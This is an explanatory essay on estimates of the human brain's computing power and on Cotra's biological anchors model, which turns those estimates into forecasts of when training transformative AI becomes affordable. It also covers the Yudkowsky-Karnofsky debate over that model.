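Carlsmith's second method starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already do. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, applied it to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends its results to the brain through about a million nerve fibers. Moravec assumed that each fiber reports on edges and movement in one patch of the visual field, ten times a second, and knew from his work on robot vision that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations:

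10⁶ fibers × 10 reports a second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations a second.

The brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, weight or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement; for example, it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's spikes would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. These networks may be larger than necessary, and Carlsmith is very unsure how much more computation they would need to cover a million fibers.

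Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, he assumes that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as much computation, and that the task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by that fraction gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

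He calls these inputs "very made-up", and he worries more fundamentally that the percentage of the visual cortex a classifier replaces may not mean anything. The visual cortex is also involved in prediction, learning and movement, and no separate piece of it does what an image classifier does. Even so, the estimates are weak evidence that the range from counting signals isn't far too low. An estimate well above 10¹⁷ would require assuming that the classifier does only about a thousandth of the work of 1 percent of the primary visual cortex.

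### Energy and communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits what any device can do with that much power. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain can therefore erase at most

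20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

A FLOP on an ordinary computer erases at least one bit, because it replaces two numbers with one from which they can't be recovered. If every brain operation that takes a FLOP to reproduce also erased at least one bit, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain.

Because of that "if", this isn't a strict upper bound. In theory, a computer can do arbitrarily complicated work while erasing almost nothing, so the laws of physics don't rule out a brain that would take more FLOP/s to match. Such a brain would have to be extraordinarily efficient, though, and the biological evidence suggests that ours isn't. A single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Each second, the brain also uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP, the chemical that powers its cells. If each useful operation takes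 at least one molecule, the limit falls to roughly 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument more convincing than the one from Landauer's principle, although it depends on facts about biology as well as physics.

His last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that neurons pass about 10¹¹ bytes a second to nearby neurons, while a V100 exchanges about ten times as much with its memory. If evolution and chip designers balance communication and calculation similarly, the brain's processing power should be no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

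*Brain performance in FLOPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, reaches a much higher figure by the same kind of reasoning. It treats each spike crossing a synapse as one step in a search through a network, a standard test of communication in supercomputers. Supercomputers perform about 500 to 600 FLOP for each such step, which would give the brain about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred because they measure communication differently and compare the brain with different machines. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate and gives them little weight.

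### How confident is Carlsmith?

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. He gives more detailed probabilities only for a narrower case, a model that has a unit for every neuron and synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain:

| FLOP/s needed to run such a model | Probability |
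|---|---|
| Less than 10¹³ | about 15 percent |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | about 30 percent |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | about 30 percent |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | about 20 percent |
| More than 10²¹ | about 5 percent |

On this estimate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has a 45 percent chance of being enough for the brain-like model. The chance is higher if the system can have any design, because some designs might need less computation than a brain-like one.

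The probabilities are Carlsmith's personal judgments. His training is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures. Agreement among published estimates adds little support, because most of them multiply the number of synapses by firing rates and would share any error in that approach.

### Emulating a brain

Some proposals require a much closer copy. Chalmers's argument for human-level AI, for example, relies mainly on simulating a brain instead of inventing a new design. Sandberg and Bostrom examined what this would take in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They also projected when the hardware would be available if computing kept improving. AI Impacts gives their figures for the three levels of detail that participants at a workshop thought most plausible:

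| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s | Supercomputer by | $1 million computer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes passing between neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron as well | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

These numbers are rough too. Carlsmith points out that the first seems inconsistent with the method used for the others, which would give 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10¹⁵ synapses × 10 FLOP per update × 1,000 updates per second).

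An early simulation gives some support to the second. In 2006, according to the roadmap, researchers simulated a network of 22 million Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer with a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Each second of simulated activity took 5,942 seconds to run, or about six million FLOP per synapse. At that rate, simulating a human brain with 10¹⁵ synapses in real time would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Modelling the far more complicated shapes of real neurons would require more computation, but better software could reduce the amount needed.

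The roadmap's first hardware date was about three years too early. Frontier, an American supercomputer, passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022. Colossus 2, a data center with the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, has a top speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, although AI chips reach such speeds using less precise arithmetic than supercomputer rankings require. If the largest data centers keep doubling in computing power every year, one will pass 10²² FLOP/s around 2030, before the roadmap's date of 2033.

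However, nobody has emulated a human brain, because the other requirements are much further from being met. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list three in their report on the state of the field: recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and building the emulation and giving it a body. They find substantial progress on all three since 2008. The best electrical probes, for instance, can now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred. That is still less than a millionth of the neurons in a human brain, but better recordings should help show which simplified models of neurons are adequate, which is the main uncertainty in Carlsmith's first method.

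Emulating a particular brain would take more than hardware and a general theory of how neurons work. Researchers must also scan that brain to find out which neurons connect and how strongly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay, compares this information to the weights of an artificial neural network. Without the weights, someone who had the hardware and understood the network's design would still have nothing useful to run.

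### Early forecasts

The best-known early forecasters were optimistic about how soon the right software would follow the hardware. Moravec scaled up his retina estimate to 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the brain, and in 1998 he predicted that cheap machines would reach this in the 2020s. Bostrom estimated the same year that human-level intelligence requires between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He got the upper figure by assuming that signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, which is at least a hundred times the rate Carlsmith uses. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶.

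| Forecaster | Predicted hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ in cheap machines in the 2020s | A $1,600 graphics card reached about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2022 |
| Bostrom, lower figure | 10¹⁴ in the best computers by 2004 to 2008 | A supercomputer reached it in 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ in the best computers by 2015 to 2024 | A supercomputer reached it in 2018 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by about 2020 | A $700 graphics card had about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020 |

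Moravec and Bostrom forecast hardware well, while Kurzweil was too optimistic by a factor of several hundred. The comparison is approximate because a "calculation" in these forecasts isn't always equivalent to a FLOP.

It is too early to judge most of their predictions about AI itself. Bostrom argued that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of this century. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges in conversation that it is human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil had a much longer and harder test in mind, but his date no longer looks far-fetched.

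Building a computer that matches a plausible estimate of the brain's processing power isn't enough to produce human-level AI. A supercomputer passed Bostrom's lower estimate in 2005, but the best language model fifteen years later, GPT-3, was still not human-level.

### Running a system and finding it

That delay is partly due to the computation needed for training, which Cotra said such forecasts left out. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so producing one token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A machine with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and enough fast memory could produce almost 300 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can read. But training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken the same machine about a hundred years.

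Carlsmith estimates only the computing power needed to run a system with the brain's abilities, not how hard it would be to find or train one. He says his figures don't imply that such systems will arrive soon. A single H100 chip has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so if he is right, some office computers may already have enough processing power to do everything a human brain can do, but they lack the software.

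Computers that perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may also lack the memory to match the brain, because the estimate covers only processing speed. If each synapse takes one byte to store, a brain's synapses take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes, which would fill the memory of at least a thousand H100s. Someone who accepts the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can therefore still think that a human-level system would need a large cluster of chips.

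The estimate is also hard to refute. If a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s fails at something people can do, the cause may be its software, so no number of failures could show that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too little. A success on less hardware would confirm that it is enough.

All four methods rest on the philosophical assumption that a powerful enough computer could in principle perform any cognitive task a brain can. Carlsmith states this assumption and says it is widely shared, but doesn't defend it. It doesn't require the brain to work like a computer or the computer to be conscious, since only the computer's inputs and outputs matter.

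Some philosophers and scientists have argued that computers can't match human thought, however much computing power they have. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no fixed program could prove. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that computers can't simulate. The usual reply is that the theorem applies only to consistent systems, and we have no proof that human reasoning is consistent. Hubert Dreyfus argued instead that human skill depends on having a body and on a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody can write down as rules. This was a powerful objection to the AI of the 1970s, which relied on hand-written rules, but it is weaker against networks that learn from examples.

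If Lucas or Penrose were right, no number of FLOP/s would be enough to reproduce some human abilities, so it would be a mistake to ask how many are needed. If computation can reproduce these abilities, Carlsmith's estimate gives forecasters a plausible figure for the computing power needed to run the finished system. Cotra starts from that figure to estimate how much compute it would take to train one.

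## How does the biological anchors model turn a brain into a date?

Cotra's report uses the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. It also estimates how much compute a developer could buy for one training run in each year up to 2100. Both estimates are ranges with probabilities attached, and comparing them gives the chance that the training run is affordable by a given year.

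The resulting date is the year when an AI project could afford to train a single transformative model, which Cotra uses as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary that Cotra commented on, describes training one big model as an unusually brute-force way to build AI. If somebody finds a cheaper way, transformative AI could come before that date.

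### A lifetime of thinking

The lifetime anchor assumes that training a transformative model takes about as much computation as a person's brain performs while growing up. Cotra uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and assumes that an intelligent person reaches peak productivity at about 32, after roughly a billion seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is only about ten times the compute of the largest training run of 2019, which produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft.

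Cotra doubts that so little would be enough, because machines need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000. Babies may also get a head start from evolution, such as a feel for faces or for how objects move. Christiano also found that human technologies tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. Cotra multiplies the estimate by 1,000, a figure she calls somewhat arbitrary, and gets 10²⁷ FLOP.

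She then makes a second adjustment because no company had trained a transformative model by 2020. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train. If a run that size, or one a few hundred times larger, could have produced a transformative model, some rich company would probably have trained one already. Cotra therefore rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP and lowers the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷, cutting most at the bottom of that range. This removes about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

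The final figure, about 10²⁸ FLOP, is 10,000 times the computation in a human childhood and youth. That factor of 10,000 comes from Cotra's views about machine learning and technology companies. In 2020, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million, while one of 10²⁸ FLOP would have cost about $100 billion.

### Hundreds of millions of years of worms

The evolution anchor starts from the computation that produced human intelligence in the first place. Cotra estimates how much computation animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared:

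10²¹ animals alive at once × 10⁴ FLOP/s each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The animal kingdom split from the rest of complex life about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, though Cotra also rounds the period up to a billion years. She uses a nematode, a tiny worm, as the average animal. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she assigns it 10,000 FLOP/s. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive today, and she assumes populations of tiny animals have stayed about that large.

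It is reasonable to ignore larger brains. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP every second, slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵, and there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

Cotra thinks engineers could improve on evolution, because animal populations are larger than an efficient search would need and survival, which depends partly on luck, is a poor test of intelligence. She still leaves the median at 10⁴¹, partly because the calculation omits some of evolution's computation, including any that took place before neurons existed. She admits that letting these errors offset each other is a fudge.

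### Training a network the size of a brain

Cotra gives most weight to three anchors that take only the brain's processing speed from biology. She estimates the training cost from the way artificial networks learn:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the amount of computation the model performs per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it needs to process three or four words. This lets Cotra compare a model with a brain even if the model runs a thousand times faster. She sets F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, in case human designs are less efficient than evolved ones.

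P is the number of parameters. Existing networks typically perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra expects a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. From these ranges she settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which gives the model about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

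K × P^α is the number of data points the model has to learn from. In Cotra's calculations, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points. For the transformative model,

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points,

or about two per parameter.

H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience in each data point. In the short-horizon version of the anchor it ranges from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median of about 32. Multiplying the central values gives

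10¹⁶ FLOP × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP.

Cotra's median is lower, at about 10³¹, and Epoch AI gives 10³². She combines whole probability distributions, so her median can differ from the product of the central values, which may explain part of the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* simplifies the formula to 10³⁰ FLOP for every second of horizon, which would give about 3 × 10³¹. If affordable compute grows as fast as it does in Cotra's model, a tenfold difference between estimates changes the date by two or three years.

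The formula leaves out the computing power needed to run the environment in which the model learns, such as a simulated world. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions this omission. The omission could matter a great deal for a model that has to learn by acting, though it matters little for one that learns from text.

### How long does it take to tell whether a model has improved?

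When a model predicts the next word of a text, the training algorithm can check the answer immediately. If the model is running a company, years may pass before anyone knows whether its decisions were good. Cotra calls effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so this range alone makes the compute estimate uncertain by about eight orders of magnitude. According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers found this part the most contentious.

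Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from the claim that, to transform the economy, a single model would need to pick up new skills in unfamiliar fields about as efficiently as a person. The standard training algorithm learns far less efficiently, and it hasn't improved dramatically in decades of use. Developers would therefore probably have to train a model to be good at learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution did this with animals, and each design took a generation to test, usually months or years. Developers might need trials of similar length to tell which of two models learns better.

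By 2020, meta-learning had achieved little. Cotra argues that her formula would predict this, using the example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model with 3 billion parameters that performs 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. Nobody would have paid that much for a program that learns video games, so its absence in 2020 is not evidence that large networks can't learn to learn.

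Developers may also be able to avoid long trials. Human raters can reward a model for behavior that usually turns out well without waiting for the result, just as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. Sometimes a short horizon is good enough. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts 20. Its excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

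Real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. If 80 percent of the training data has a one-second horizon, 80 percent of the rest has a ten-second horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20 percent instead, the average is 4.4 years. The second mixture requires about 150,000 times as much compute as the first, and in 2020 there was no good way to tell which was closer to the truth.

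Cotra splits the range of horizon lengths into three anchors. Short horizons run up to about 17 minutes, medium horizons from there to about 12 days, and long horizons from 12 days to 32 years.

### The genome anchor

Evolution selected genomes, which guided the growth of brains, rather than the strength of each synapse. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, much less than a full list of synapse strengths would take. The genome anchor therefore gives the model only about 750 million parameters, so it needs far fewer data points, but keeps the processing speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Each data point is long because the anchor is modeled on evolution, which tests designs over a generation. Cotra uses data point lengths, or horizons, of 1 to 32 years, and her median for the training compute is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

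She doubts that researchers could soon build such a model. Each parameter would have to control more than ten million FLOP per subjective second, compared with about 30 in her ordinary network, and nobody knows how to design one. She finds it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much of a model's training has to involve long horizons, with the rest using data that takes less computation to train on.

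The video-game example counts against both versions. If the cost of training a model to learn how to learn depended on the size of a mouse's genome, which is about the same as ours, a model that picked up new games quickly would have cost less than $3 million. Several companies could easily have afforded that by 2020, and researchers had been trying to build one.

### Weighing the anchors

Cotra assigns each anchor a probability of being the best guide to the smallest amount of compute that would be enough with 2020 methods:

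| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5 percent |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20 percent |
| Genome | Brain's speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10 percent |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 percent |
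| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15 percent |
| Evolution | Computation by all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10 percent |
| None | More compute than any anchor predicts | – | 10 percent |

These are the report's figures. Some summaries differ, and Epoch AI's gives 15 percent to short horizons and 20 percent to long ones.

Cotra starts from the long-horizon anchor, which she calls a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side. It assumes an ordinary neural network somewhat larger than a brain and no way to avoid long trials. She gives an 80 percent chance that this much compute or less would be enough to train transformative AI. She can understand someone putting the chance at one in three, but not much lower.

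Anyone who expects a lower requirement must reject at least one of the default assumptions. The short and medium anchors assume that developers find a way to avoid long trials. Cotra thinks developers could plausibly shorten a horizon of months to hours or days, but she is less confident that they could shorten it to seconds, so she gives the medium anchor the most weight.

Cotra gives the last 10 percent of her probability to the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used wouldn't be enough. She thinks 25 percent would also be defensible, but doesn't see how anyone could justify 50. One reason is that machine learning had already done much better than evolution on some tasks. At 10²⁵ FLOP a second, evolution took a hundredth of a second to perform as much computation as AlphaStar's entire training run. If computers needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should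 have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

As MacAskill pointed out, Cotra chose these weights herself. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the medium-horizon anchor to the evolution anchor would make the forecast date noticeably later.

### What developers can afford

For the other half of the model, Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, which would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. In the model, chips get cheaper after 2025, budgets grow, and better methods reduce the compute needed to train a transformative AI.

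Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by about six orders of magnitude. Hadshar quotes her reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than before, but the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology. Cotra didn't want to extend the trend from one slow decade over a period several times as long. She also expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold. She had not interviewed any hardware experts, and thought these forecasts were the most likely in her report to be "knowably mistaken".

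Cotra bases her spending forecast on what a large technology company could raise. She reasons that by 2040 such a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars building a transformative model, using its cash and borrowing against its market value. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take up much of this, leaving about $100 billion for the final training run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra rounds this to two years, while Hadshar lists 2.5.

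Spending can't double forever, so the model caps it at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, after which it grows 3 percent a year with the economy. Cotra based the cap on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of a year's GDP, spread over five years. The Apollo program cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but can't measure progress toward a transformative model before one exists. She also capped the total gain, from 100-fold for the anchors that require the least compute to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor,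 because a hypothesis that already requires little compute leaves less room for improvement. She spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model.

As long as all three trends continue, the ratio of the compute a developer can afford to the compute required grows tenfold about every two and a half years.

### Combining the two halves

For each year, the model works out how likely it is that each anchor's requirement is within reach, multiplies that chance by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results:

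P(affordable by year Y) = sum over anchors of [weight × P(requirement in Y ≤ compute affordable in Y)].

For example, if the medium-horizon anchor had a 60 percent chance of being within reach in some year, it would contribute 0.3 × 60, or 18 percentage points. The "none" row contributes nothing, because Cotra assumes that nobody will build transformative AI this century if it requires more computation than evolution used. That row has a 10 percent weight, so the total cannot exceed 90 percent.

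A simplified calculation with Cotra's central settings shows roughly what developers can afford. It takes 1 percent of US GDP to be $210 billion in 2020. The probabilities in the last column are the full model's results, as Epoch AI reports them:

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Chance that this is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | about 8 percent |
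| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁰ | $510 billion | 2 × 10³² | about 47 percent |
| 2100 | 10²⁴ | $2.2 trillion | 2 × 10³⁶ | about 78 percent |

In 2030, developers can afford roughly the median compute requirement of the lifetime anchor, but that anchor has a weight of only 5 percent. At least three of the eight percentage points must therefore come from the chance that the requirement under one of the other anchors is far below its median.

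The situation is very different in 2050. Better methods have by then lowered all the requirements:

| Anchor | Compute requirement halves every | Largest total gain | Rough median in 2050 | Below 2 × 10³² FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 10²⁹ | Yes |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 10³¹ | Yes |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10³¹ | Yes |
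| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2 × 10³⁴ | No |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2 × 10³⁷ | No |

The four anchors within reach have a combined weight of 65 percent. The model's total for 2050 is lower because each of them has a substantial chance of requiring more computation than its median estimate. The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight and has only just come within reach, so it strongly affects when the total passes one-half. The total does so in 2052, which Cotra rounds to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

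By 2100, even the evolution anchor's median has fallen to about 10³⁶ FLOP, half of what developers can afford. But the curve has almost stopped rising by then. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* attributes this mostly to the limits Cotra set. Gains from better methods run out after about 45 years and gains from cheaper chips after about 50, leaving only economic growth, which at 3 percent a year takes 78 years to produce a tenfold increase. The 22 percent chance that a transformative model is still unaffordable in 2100 therefore depends heavily on those limits, and it would shrink if chips could improve by eight orders of magnitude instead of six.

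The date also depends heavily on the forecasts of prices and spending, which are easier to check than the anchors. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's anchors but replaced five of her inputs on prices, spending and progress in methods with median forecasts from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. They expected prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. With these inputs, the chance of affording a transformative model by 2050 dropped from 46 to 20 percent, and the median date moved to about 2090. The slower growth in spending made the most difference.

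Cotra thought her model probably overstates the chances of transformative AI in the first few years, because obstacles such as regulation could delay a model even if developers can afford it. She thought it probably understates the chances more than 50 years out, because researchers will have had time to find approaches that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. She considered the model most useful for the decades in between, which include her median date of 2050.

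## Does the brain tell us how much compute a machine needs?

Cotra's model produces a useful date only if the computation done by a brain, or by the evolution of brains, is evidence of how much a machine would need. Yudkowsky denied this connection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, answered him in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021).

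### Twenty watts

Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Yudkowsky thinks forecasts based on the brain's computation are no better:

1. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the brain's 20 watts tells us nothing about how much power AGI will need.
2. They will use computation just as differently.
3. So the brain's FLOP/s tells us nothing about how much computation AGI will need.

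He thinks the inference from computation looks more respectable only because we know less about it. We know how cells burn fuel and how chips draw current, so we can see that comparing them is hopeless. We don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will, so he argues that we can't infer one from the other.

He does describe some differences between brains and chips. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does in a moment of perception can take at most about 100 consecutive steps. The brain makes up for this by running huge numbers of neurons in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps in sequence and use them to imitate parallel processing, whereas slow parallel parts can't generally imitate a long sequence of steps. Some jobs that take a brain an enormous number of operations might therefore take a chip far fewer. This is a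 good reason to think that a skilled designer could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain, but not a reason to expect any particular amount.

Karnofsky replies that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts behaved as computation does. For that, AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and now be within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's consumption. He also thinks scientists are more likely to match how efficiently the brain uses computation, which depends on software, than how efficiently it uses power, which depends on hardware.

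Comparisons with insects and spiders are loose. Cotra judged that AlphaStar, which performs about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, was about as impressive as a honeybee. Astral Codex Ten asked what they were supposed to be impressive at: "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" Yudkowsky imagines Moravec in 1988 having to explain why supercomputers didn't already match the vision and agility of spiders, as they should have if engineers could use computation as well as evolution did.

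Karnofsky's better evidence is that AI improves as it uses more computation. That makes computation more sensible to track than watts, but it doesn't show that the amount the brain uses is the amount a machine needs. Anyone who uses the brain's figure also has to assume that human designs are within a few orders of magnitude of natural ones, as Christiano found they were for other technologies.

### Will new methods make the estimate obsolete?

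Yudkowsky's other main argument is that the date of AGI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Of these, forecasters can chart only the hardware people have. He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could predict when the disaster would happen without knowing the current minimum.

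Cotra's model allows for steadily improving methods, but Yudkowsky answers that methods don't improve steadily. If the compute requirement halved at a steady rate, programmers with 2006 techniques could have built a program that played professional-level Go by using 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers, so they had no good way to use the extra compute.

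Computer chess provides evidence for both sides. In a comparison that Astral Codex Ten quotes from Christiano, a modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning far more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to have contributed more. But the 1995 programs could not have reached the standard of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware, so new methods were indispensable for that. Cotra's question is harder in the same way, because no machine had reached the level she asks about, and perhaps no amount of compute could reach it with the methods of 2020.

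Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, defended the focus on hardware by arguing that much progress in methods depends on it, since more compute lets researchers run more experiments. Mark Xu added that each method benefits from extra compute only up to a point, and that new methods mainly raise that point. Vanessa Kosoy applied this to the anchors, reasoning that if researchers always find the best method for a given amount of compute soon after they get it, they will match biology by the time they have as much compute as biology used, and sooner if biology used it inefficiently. But she found it suspicious that performance should keep rising smoothly with compute across very different methods.

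New methods could also require more compute. Deep learning, for example, needs far more than Moravec had imagined. Yudkowsky still thinks the requirement tends to fall because knowledge accumulates. In 1960, he suggests, the known route to AGI that needed the least compute might have been to rerun evolution, using about 10⁴³ FLOP. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, cut that by about ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries should bring the requirement closer to that of running a single brain. He offers this argument only to people who insist on using biological anchors, and he doesn't think it can give a date for AGI.

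Karnofsky agrees that a dramatically new approach is possible, but he sees no reason to be confident that one will arrive by 2040. When he wrote, deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He suspects that researchers changed approach more often before 2012 because they were making less progress. Astral Codex Ten judged that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened by early 2026.

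### An upper bound, if the expensive route works

Cotra has a more general answer, which doesn't require predicting the method. Once developers can afford her brute-force approach, she argues, somebody will plausibly build transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route". In full:

1. By year Y, developers can afford to train a transformative model by brute force.
2. Brute force would work.
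3. If someone finds a cheaper way first, developers can use that instead.
4. So transformative AI is possible by about Y, and perhaps earlier.

On this argument, the model gives a *soft upper bound*, a date by which transformative AI is likely to be possible, though it may well arrive earlier. This is a good reply to the objection about unforeseen methods, but only if step 2 holds. Cotra acknowledges that she is assuming local search, which improves an AI model through many small adjustments, could in theory produce a transformative one. She also thinks other distortions push her estimates in the opposite direction, so she treats the result as a rough central estimate rather than a cautious one.

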